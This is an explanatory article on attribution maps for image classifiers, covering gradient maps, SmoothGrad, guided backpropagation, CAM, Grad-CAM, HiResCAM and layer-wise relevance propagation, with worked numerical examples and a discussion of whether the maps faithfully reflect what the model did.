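# Attribution methods for image models: how they work, why they matured first, and what they can prove

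## What an attribution map shows

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". An attribution method takes one such prediction and scores each pixel or region of the picture by how much it mattered to that label. Arranged in the shape of the picture, the scores form an attribution map, usually shown as a coloured overlay with the important parts in red or yellow. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists seven names for these maps, including sensitivity map, saliency map and feature relevance, and "heat map" is also common. "Saliency map" can also mean a prediction of where people will look in a picture.

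### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers. The classifier uses them to compute a class score (also called a logit) for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), one of the first papers on attribution for deep networks, produced 1,000 scores per picture, one for each class. A last step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

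Attribution methods usually use the class score rather than the probability. The probability of "zebra" can rise just because the score of "horse" has fallen, so a map of the probability mixes evidence for zebras with evidence against other classes. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score for this reason when they generated artificial images to represent a class, and they found that maximising the probability instead made the images less distinct.

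Many layers of computation lie between the pixels and the scores. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small learned filters over its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of values that are high where the filter's pattern occurs, and the next layer filters those maps. Feature maps keep the picture's spatial layout but get coarser with each layer, so one cell near the end may represent a large area of the original. A vision transformer first cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels. At that size, a picture 224 pixels on each side gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Every patch then exchanges information with every other through an operation called attention.

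The remaining tool is the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel is changed slightly. If the gradient at some pixel is 3, raising that pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. This is approximate because a deep network's score is not linear in its pixels, so the gradient is only reliable for images close to the current one. A single backward pass through the network, the same procedure used in training, computes the gradient for all pixels at once.

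### The definition

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the definition that later work mostly follows. For a function F that represents the network, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline x′, which is a reference input representing the absence of content, such as a black image, an attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). They include the baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause. Some authors leave the baseline out of the notation. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define one contribution per input feature for a chosen class, and call the contributions an attribution map when they are arranged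 in the shape of the input.

An attribution method takes a model, an input and sometimes a baseline, and returns one number per pixel. This description leaves open what a pixel's "contribution" means. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method makes assumptions about what it means for a feature to matter. They also warn against reading the numbers as causal effects, which most methods can estimate only under further assumptions about how the data arose.

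Training data attribution scores each training example, rather than each pixel, by how far it pushed the model towards or away from a prediction. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) point out that a pixel map may highlight a zebra's stripes but doesn't show whether the model learned stripes from zebras or from some unrelated pattern in the training set. They also note that a list of influential training images doesn't show which part of each image mattered. Their method combines the two approaches and scores regions of training images.

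### Three pixels, two maps

A linear model is enough to show how much the word "contribution" leaves open. Suppose a picture has three grey pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the class score is

S(x) = 4x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ + 0.5

For a picture with the values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, the score comes to 1.2.

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
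| 3 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |

In a linear model, a pixel's weight is also its gradient, and it measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed. Ranked by the size of their weights, the pixels come in the order 1, 3, 2. A natural measure of how much each pixel contributed to the score of 1.2 is its weight times its value, which gives the order 2, 3, 1. The ranking is reversed even though the model has no hidden layers.

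The weight measures sensitivity, and weight times value measures contribution. The contributions add up to 0.7, which is the score of 1.2 minus the 0.5 that an all-black picture would get. This property is called completeness. The baseline here is black, and a white baseline would give different contributions. The weights add up to 3, which is how fast the score rises if all three pixels brighten together, so they do not divide the 1.2 into shares.

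The early literature did not clearly separate sensitivity from contribution. Simonyan and colleagues motivate their method with a linear model and treat the size of the weights as the importance of the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues also start from linear models, but observe that practitioners debug them by inspecting the products of weights and input values. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity concerns what would make the picture more or less a car, while contribution concerns what makes it a car.

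Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. If someone has $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, an extra dollar in the second would add nearly ten times as much as one in the first. Yet the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000. Both measures are correct. Someone who wants to change the prediction needs to know the effect of an extra dollar, while someone who wants to explain it needs to know how much each investment contributes to the total.

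If pixel 1 were exactly black, encoded as 0, its contribution would be zero whatever its weight. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If the gradient is multiplied by pixel values with black encoded as 0, the ball never appears in the map. Which colour disappears depends on the encoding. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on pictures from which they had subtracted the average image, so zero meant an average colour, and a ball of that colour would disappear instead of a black one.

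The linear model is also the only case in which a map can describe the whole model, because its weights are the same for every picture. A map of contributions applies only to the picture it was made from. In a deep network the gradient also changes from picture to picture, so both kinds of map describe a single prediction. To study a class as a whole, researchers use other tools, such as generating an artificial image with a very high score for "car". Montavon and colleagues call the generated image an interpretation of the class and the map an explanation of one decision. A map for one chest X-ray is not evidence about the model's prediction for the next one, at least not without many more maps.

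The words "local" and "global" each have two meanings in these papers. Most authors call a method local if it explains one prediction and global if it describes the model. Ancona and colleagues use "local" for sensitivity and "global" for contribution. The weights of a linear model are therefore a local attribution in their paper and a global one in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020).

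### Signs and colours

Most methods produce signed numbers. In a contribution map, a positive score marks a pixel that raised the class score, usually shown in red, and a negative score marks one that lowered it, usually shown in blue. Many published maps discard the sign. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient in each of a pixel's three colour channels and kept the largest. Montavon and colleagues describe summing the three channels instead. For a pixel with channel scores of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, the first rule gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.

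There is a decent argument for dropping the sign of a gradient. Smilkov and colleagues note that the gradient is positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright background, although both are equally good evidence for a ball. They found absolute values clearer on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, but the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset.

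Taking absolute values hides negative evidence. In the three-pixel example, a map of absolute contributions gives pixel 3 a score of 0.6, as if it supported a class that it counted against, and the scores add up to 1.9 instead of the 0.7 they were supposed to divide. Ancona and colleagues confirmed that negative evidence exists in real networks by showing that blanking out pixels with negative scores raised the class score. They also found that gradient-based methods often got the sign wrong on a large ImageNet network, so a blue patch is not always reliable.

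To convert the scores into colours, researchers usually rescale each map so that its values run from 0 to 1. The strongest pixel then gets the brightest colour however small its score was, and two maps with very different totals can look equally vivid. A few extreme pixels can also take up most of the colour range and leave the rest almost black, which is why Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile. *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on vision transformers, removes negative scores, divides by the 99th percentile, enlarges the patch-level map to the size of the picture by smooth interpolation, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The enlargement produces the soft outlines. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets everything below the 80th percentile to a single lower value, so four-fifths of the map is a uniform background that a reader could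 easily mistake for a finding about the model.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how much the display affects people's judgments of a map. They chose maps that imperfectly matched the object in the photograph, and divided 90 participants evenly among three displays: a plain mask of everything above a threshold, contour lines, and a heat map. In each of 60 trials, the participant saw one map drawn nine times, with different thresholds or colour ranges, and picked the versions that captured the object.

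When the map barely overlapped the object, the type of display made little difference. As the overlap grew, people accepted heat maps and contours more readily than masks. A rise of 0.1 in overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was associated with about 0.8 more accepted heat maps out of nine, compared with 0.4 more masks. For one photograph of a polar bear, a participant with heat maps accepted six versions and a participant with masks accepted three, although the underlying scores were identical. People also accepted maps that extended beyond the object more readily than maps that covered too little of it.

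### Faithful and plausible

Zhao and colleagues asked whether the map matched the object, which is a separate question from whether it matched what the model did. To discuss the second question, the field has borrowed two terms from natural language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

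Suppose a classifier labels pictures "boat" whenever they contain open water. An attribution map that highlights the hull would look right but be unfaithful, since the classifier relies on the water. Readers could discover the problem only from a map that highlights the water, even though that map would look like a mistake. The 2020 paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. This seems correct for images, because the hull map would leave readers more confident in a broken model than if they had no map at all.

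Ancona and colleagues object that judging attribution methods by eye favours those whose maps match human expectations over those that stay closer to the network's behaviour. Smilkov and colleagues, who had no ground truth, assessed their maps partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, a test the water map would have failed. Some processing steps also make a map look better for reasons unrelated to the model. Smilkov and colleagues warn that multiplying the gradient by the pixel values can add the photograph's own edges to the map even where the gradient has none, and a map that follows edges looks convincing whether or not the model used them.

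An implausible map is also hard to interpret. Molnar gave a standard ImageNet network a photograph of a dog beside a book, and the network classified it as a greyhound with a probability of 35%. Two gradient methods highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. A third method, Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions using the last feature maps, highlighted only the book. The map alone doesn't show whether the network relied on the book, or relied on the dog and Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong object. Sundararajan and colleagues identify this difficulty in telling a strange model from a bad method as the basic obstacle to testing attribution by experiment.

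Researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, such as removing the highlighted pixels and recording how far the model's score falls. Each proxy has its own assumptions. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advised researchers not to claim faithfulness until someone finds a ground truth for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, where the same difficulty arises, still calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

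## 2010 to 2017: maps from gradients and from convolutional feature maps

The simplest attribution map is the gradient itself. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed it for classifiers of every kind, in a paper that reached a journal in 2010, shortly before deep networks took over image recognition. For a classifier with two classes, they defined the explanation vector at an input x₀ as

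η(x₀) = ∇p(x₀)

where p is the probability of the positive class and ∇p is its gradient.

One of their test cases was a classifier that separated handwritten twos from eights in 16-by-16-pixel images. It was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that outputs a decision without a probability, so they fitted a second model to imitate its decisions and took the gradient of that model. The two models disagreed on 2% of the test digits. For some of the twos, the map highlighted blank pixels where added strokes would turn the two into an eight. A measure of sensitivity should highlight those pixels, but the result would puzzle anyone who expected the map to mark the ink that made the digit a two.

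Stronger evidence came from chemistry, where part of the answer was already known, as it rarely is for image classifiers. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of 6,512 compounds cause mutations, and described each compound by its counts of 142 substructures. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient, nine of the ten known harmful ones were near the top. The individual gradients also reflected an exception. Epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but not if it is a steroid, and nearly all the epoxide gradients for steroids were just below zero.

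The method fails where the classifier is most certain. If the probability is at its maximum, its slope is zero, and so is the explanation vector. Baehrens and colleagues suggested using second derivatives at such points, which can identify the relevant input but not the direction of its effect. Where the probability is flat over a whole region, second derivatives don't help either. For that case they proposed imitating the classifier with a smoother model, whose gradient can still capture the coarse structure at points not too far from the boundary between the classes. In a network that ends in softmax, the gradient of the probability of class c is

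∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c (∂S_c/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂Sⱼ/∂xᵢ)

where S stands for the class scores and the sum runs over all classes j, including c. When p_c is close to 1, the sum is almost equal to ∂S_c/∂xᵢ, and the whole map shrinks towards zero.

Simonyan and colleagues avoided this by using the class score, which has no ceiling at 1. Around a given picture I₀, they approximated the score by a linear function,

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b

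where w is the gradient at I₀. They also described the pixels with large gradients as those that need the least change to move the score the most, and expected them to lie on the object. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the calculus, and the missing strokes of the twos are a counterexample. A class score can also level off, which leaves important pixels with gradients near zero. This problem, called saturation, later motivated methods that divide the score among the pixels.

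Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps on the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, which requires identifying the class of an object and drawing a box around it. They took the top 5% of pixels in the map as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, and a colour segmentation algorithm assigned the rest. For 46.4% of the test pictures, none of their five guesses was right. The winning entry, which was trained on hand-drawn boxes, had an error of 29.9%, and their own entry from the year before, also trained on boxes, had 50.0%. Their 2013 result was impressive for a network trained only on labels. But it depended partly on the segmentation step, since a map that marks only a dog's face can still lead to a box around the whole dog if the fur is all one colour.

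### Averaging away the noise

A raw gradient map of a photograph looks like noise that is very roughly concentrated around the object. Smilkov and colleagues favoured the explanation that the gradient changes so sharply between nearly identical images that its value for any single image means little. They also considered that the scattered pixels might really matter to the network, which would make the map correct despite the noise, and that the gradient might be a poor measure of importance.

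To check this, they changed a picture in small steps into a copy with faint random noise and tracked the red, green and blue derivatives of one pixel. The original and the copy looked the same to the eye, and the network classified every picture along the way correctly. Yet the pixel's derivatives changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the picture.

The building blocks of these networks make such jumps unsurprising. Most convolutional networks of the period pass their filter responses through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

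ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps where one linear piece meets the next. Suppose that as a pixel brightens, the score rises with a slope of 5 for a thousandth of the pixel's range, falls with a slope of −3 for the next thousandth, and keeps alternating. The gradient is then 5 or −3, depending on the pixel's exact value, although the score rises with an average slope of about 1 over any visible change in brightness.

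SmoothGrad estimates this overall slope by averaging. It adds random noise to the picture n times, computes a gradient map M for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The averaging also works with any other gradient-based method. In a random sample of 200 pictures, they found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. Training the network on noisy pictures also cleaned up the maps, and combining this training with averaging worked best.

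Smilkov and colleagues made all of these judgments by eye, including the choice of σ, so the judgments are evidence that the maps are more plausible, not that they are more faithful. They called their explanation a conjecture and allowed that noise might instead sharpen the maps by affecting some textures more than others. An averaged map also describes the network's behaviour on many noisy copies of the image, which may differ from its behaviour on the original.

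Some of the copies are not valid pictures. If a pixel is pure white, half of the random draws make it brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples, estimates its share at up to 12.62%, and adapts the sampling to reduce it. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) covers two other variants. NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights instead of the picture, and FusionGrad adds it to both.

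### Changing the rule at the ReLU

Other researchers got cleaner pictures by altering the backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a deconvolutional network to show what pattern in a picture activated a particular feature map. The method starts from one value in that feature map, sets all the others in the layer to zero, and works back to the pixels layer by layer. At each layer it reverses the pooling, then applies a ReLU and flipped versions of the layer's filters. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the method records where each maximum was on the forward pass and puts the signal back there.

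The nine image patches that most strongly activated one feature map seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects. Zeiler and Fergus also found flaws in the first two layers of a well-known network, and improved its accuracy by using smaller filters and a smaller stride.

Simonyan and colleagues then showed that the reversed network is the same as ordinary backpropagation except in how it treats ReLUs. On the backward pass, each ReLU receives a signal from the layer above and either passes it down or blocks it. The true gradient passes the signal if the ReLU's input on the forward pass was positive. The deconvolutional rule passes the signal if the signal itself is positive, regardless of the forward input. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two conditions in guided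 backpropagation, which passes the signal only if both the forward input and the signal are positive.

Three ReLUs are enough to see the difference.

| ReLU | Forward input | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolutional rule | Guided rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

ReLU A was active and lowered the class score, and only the gradient preserves this negative evidence. ReLU B was inactive for this picture, so its gradient is correctly 0 because a small change in its input would have changed nothing. The deconvolutional rule still passes a signal of 4 through B. Guided backpropagation avoids that error but drops the negative evidence at A, as it does at every layer.

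Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because their network had no max pooling. Without the recorded positions of the pooling maxima, the deconvolutional method produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. Their new rule, guided backpropagation, produced crisp eyes, noses and outlines with or without those positions. They noted that neither rule computes a true gradient. They too were trying to visualise what features respond to. Problems arose when people used these pictures to explain decisions.

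Deconvolutional and guided backpropagation maps hardly depend on the class they are supposed to explain. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave the standard VGG-16 network a photograph of a tabby cat and made maps for the top class and several randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps changed greatly from class to class, while the deconvolutional and guided maps stayed almost the same.

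Their explanation is that both rules partly reconstruct the photograph. They proved that in a small network with random weights and many filters, the guided backpropagation map converges to the input picture whatever the class. Each filter that responds positively to a patch resembles the patch slightly. The guided rule adds up these filters with only positive weights, so their random differences cancel and the patch remains. The true gradient mixes positive and negative weights, so the patch cancels too, leaving noise. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, about a thousand filters are enough for a good reconstruction. The deconvolutional rule behaves similarly if the network has max pooling.

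The proof assumes random weights, so it does not directly apply to trained networks. But the tabby cat maps came from a trained network and are consistent with the same explanation. Later experiments that randomised the weights of trained networks found the same weakness in guided backpropagation.

### Class activation mapping

Pixel-level maps were either noisy or nearly the same for every class. Another approach stops the backward pass at the last convolutional feature maps. These are coarse, often 14 by 14 cells, but they keep the layout of the picture, and the filters that produce them respond to things like wheels and faces. In many networks the layers after them are fully connected, so each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs and the layout is lost.

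Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks with a much simpler ending. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its mean, and one fully connected layer computes the class scores from the means. Write A_k(i, j) for the value of feature map k at cell (i, j), Z for the number of cells in a map, and w_k for the weight that connects feature map k to the class. The class score is

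S = Σₖ w_k · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ A_k(i, j)

Both steps are sums, so their order doesn't matter, and the cells can go on the outside:

S = Σᵢⱼ [ (1/Z) Σₖ w_k A_k(i, j) ]

The expression in square brackets gives one number per cell. These numbers add up to the class score, and together they form the class activation map, or CAM. Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling as a sum rather than a mean, which removes the 1/Z but does not change the map once it is rescaled for display.

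This derivation is exact because everything after the last feature maps is linear. CAM is therefore the "weight times value" of the three-pixel example, with feature cells in place of pixels. It satisfies completeness relative to a baseline in which all the features are zero (Zhou and colleagues left out the constant term, which had little effect on accuracy). CAM does not explain the convolutional layers below those maps. To display the result, Zhou and colleagues enlarged the grid and laid it over the photograph, assuming that each cell stands for the part of the photograph beneath it.

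Most networks did not have this ending, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers, add a new ending and retrain. After this change, VGGnet, a family of networks that includes VGG-16, got 33.4% of pictures wrong on its first guess, up from 31.2%. For AlexNet, an older network, the error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

To locate an object, they kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. Their best network, a modified GoogLeNet, had a top-5 localisation error of 42.9% on the test set, against 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. With a hand-tuned scheme that proposed both tight and loose boxes, the error fell to 37.1%. In the abstract, they compare that figure with the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on boxes. A GoogLeNet trained on boxes is the fairer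 comparison, and its error was much lower, at 26.7%.

The type of pooling also affected the maps. A version of GoogLeNet with max pooling classified about as well as one with mean pooling but localised worse, with a top-5 localisation error of 45.26% on the validation set compared with 43.00%. Zhou and colleagues explain that a maximum depends on one distinctive part of the object, while a mean rises with every part the network finds. A map may therefore cover the whole object because of how the network was built and trained.

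### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to retrain. In a network without the special ending there is no single weight w_k for each feature map, so they used the average gradient of the class score over the cells of that map:

α_k = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂A_k(i, j)

The attribution map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

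L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ α_k A_k(i, j) )

If the network ends in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, the gradient at every cell of feature map k is w_k/Z, and so is the average. The sum inside the ReLU is then the class activation map, up to the constant factor 1/Z, so Grad-CAM generalises CAM. It needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and works for any output that has a gradient with respect to the feature maps, including a caption or the answer to a question. In one example, the question was about the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. Grad-CAM highlighted the lower part of the hydrant for the answer "red" and the cap for "yellow".

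The final ReLU is easy to overlook, but it changes what the map means. Take a network with mean pooling and two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The only nonzero value in the first is a 4 at the top left, and the only one in the second is a 2 at the bottom right. The class weights are 0.5 and −1. The means are 1 and 0.5, so the class score is

S = 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0

With four cells per map, α₁ is 0.5/4 = 0.125 and α₂ is −1/4 = −0.25. Before the ReLU, the map therefore has 0.125 × 4 = 0.5 at the top left and −0.25 × 2 = −0.5 at the bottom right. The evidence for and against the class cancels, as it should for a score of 0. The ReLU then sets the −0.5 to 0, and rescaling turns the remaining 0.5 into the brightest red, so the reader sees a strong hot spot for a class that scored 0.

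The paper's own demonstrations include a similar case. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999 and gave "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise. It also means that Grad-CAM can produce a sharp, well-placed map for a class the network has almost ruled out, so a Grad-CAM picture needs the prediction printed next to it.

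Selvaraju and colleagues kept the ReLU because it improved localisation. In a simplified version of the test, removing it raised the top-1 error from 59.65% to 74.98%, since the maps then included objects of other classes. In the full test, they drew boxes around everything above 15% of the maximum. The results for VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation set were as follows.

| Method | Localisation error, top-1 | Localisation error, top-5 | Classification error, top-1 |
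|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map with colour segmentation | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| CAM, after changing and retraining the network | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM and CAM scored about the same, and Grad-CAM did not require changing the network. Locating objects without hand-drawn boxes was a goal in itself at the time, but these figures are poor evidence of faithfulness because the test rewards maps that cover the whole object, even if the network relied on only part of it. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to train a segmentation network, one result covered only the faces of two people and missed their clothes. They counted it as a failure and suggested that the faces were the most distinctive part. But a map of only the faces could have been a correct explanation of the classifier.

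The Grad-CAM paper also tested faithfulness more directly, by comparing each method's maps with maps made by covering patches of the picture and recording the drop in the class score. Over 2,510 pictures, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did best of the three, but its agreement with the patch-covering maps was still weak.

### Guided Grad-CAM and its user studies

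A 14 by 14 grid cannot show whiskers or stripes, and it tends to miss thin objects such as bicycles. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore enlarged the Grad-CAM map, multiplied it pixel by pixel by the guided backpropagation map, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. For "tiger cat", it highlighted the cat and not the dog next to it. It also showed the cat's stripes, which the researchers took to be important for predicting that kind of cat.

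That last inference is doubtful. Grad-CAM highlights the cat rather than the dog, but the stripes come from guided backpropagation, which would draw them for almost any class if Nie and colleagues are right. The picture therefore gives evidence about the region but little about the detail inside it.

Both of the paper's user studies tested these combined maps. In one, 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw maps made from photographs that contained objects of exactly two categories, and had to say which category each map depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50%, so the guided backpropagation maps carried no usable information about the class, and adding Grad-CAM helped modestly. Workers did slightly better with deconvolutional maps alone, at 53.33%, than with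 guided backpropagation maps, although Selvaraju and colleagues thought the guided backpropagation maps looked nicer.

The other study tested whether maps could help people recognise the better of two networks. It compared VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet (79.09 against 69.20 in mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure), using only pictures that both had classified correctly. For each picture, 54 workers saw one map from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

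People favoured the more accurate network, VGG-16, but their preference was almost as strong when the maps barely depended on the class. Perhaps VGG-16 produces tidier pictures. With only one pair of networks, the study cannot show whether people favoured it for that reason or because the maps gave them insight into how the two networks decide.

A less formal exercise in the same paper is more persuasive. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine, and it reached 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair. The search results were skewed, as 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures the same, and retrained the network. It then reached 90%, and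 its maps highlighted white coats and stethoscopes. The maps only suggested the bias, which the researchers confirmed by counting the pictures and retraining the network.

### The objection to averaging

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight by averaging the gradient of the class score over all positions in the map. This average hides any differences in how the score responds to the same feature in different places. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that Grad-CAM can therefore only scale a whole map or reverse its sign. It cannot strengthen one part of a map and weaken another, even where the network does, so it sometimes highlights places that the network did not use.

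Their remedy, HiResCAM, is to skip the averaging and multiply each cell by its own gradient:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂S/∂A_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j)

For example, a network might have a single 2 by 2 feature map and a fully connected layer with a separate weight for each cell. If the weights are 3, 0, 0 and −1, their average is (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

| Cell | Feature value | Weight | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
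| Top left | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The class score is 2 × 3 + 2 × 0 + 2 × (−1) = 4, which is also the sum of the HiResCAM column. Grad-CAM marks three cells as equally important, although one raised the score, one had no effect on it, and one lowered it.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM, when applied to the last convolutional layer, reflects the calculation of the score in this way for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. In experiments on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of labelled photographs, they found that Grad-CAM often produced larger and smoother patches than HiResCAM. Grad-CAM can also miss regions that contributed to the score. For one photograph, it suggested that the network had predicted "potted plant" from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other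 parts had contributed too.

The objection matters more for some networks than for others. If a network ends in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. ResNets, which are very widely used, end this way. VGG-16, which Selvaraju and colleagues used for most of their tests, ends in three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. Averaging the gradients loses information in VGG-16, but the HiResCAM proof doesn't apply because the score isn't a weighted sum of the last feature maps. HiResCAM's guarantee is new and useful only for networks that have a single fully connected layer and no pooling before it. Even for those networks, it applies to cells of the feature maps, each of which may depend on a large part of the photograph.

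Researchers now use both methods on networks that the proof doesn't cover. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) applies them to DINOv2, a vision transformer, and compares the maps with lesions that experts outlined in 49 retinal images. Grad-CAM needs some adaptation for transformers because they have no convolutional feature maps.

Many other variants keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change the weights. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted average of the positive ones, to cope better with several objects of the same class. LayerCAM multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell, as HiResCAM does, but discards negative gradients first. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the picture with each feature map in turn, runs the network on the result, and weights the feature map by the class score.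 For VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps, that takes 512 extra forward passes per picture.

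## 2015 to 2017: dividing the class score among the pixels

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A network's output can rise from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stay at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives the input no importance, although the output would be 0 if the input were 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because 2 × 0 is 0.

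An image classifier can saturate in the same way when a picture contains more evidence than it needs. Suppose the score for "fire engine" reaches its maximum as soon as a ladder or a siren is clearly visible. In a picture with both, a small change to either doesn't affect the score, so both gradients are zero. These gradients measure sensitivity correctly, but they don't show which parts of the picture produced the score.

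Between 2015 and 2017, researchers published several methods that divide the class score into shares, one per pixel. In terms of the three-pixel example, they measure contribution instead of sensitivity. The shares are obvious for a linear model, and the methods differ in how they extend this division to a deep network.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed passing the class score backwards through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, gives the output neuron of the chosen class a relevance equal to its score, and all other output neurons a relevance of zero. It then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons in the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. The guiding idea is conservation, which means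 that the relevances in every layer must add up to the class score, as stated in *What is relevant in a text document?*, an application of LRP to text.

Many ways of dividing relevance would satisfy this. The most basic is the epsilon rule, which divides it in proportion to what each input contributed. Write z_ij for the value of neuron i times the weight that connects it to neuron j in the next layer, and z_j for the sum of these products over all inputs of neuron j. Then the relevance of neuron i is

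R_i = Σⱼ [ z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ] · R_j

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero.

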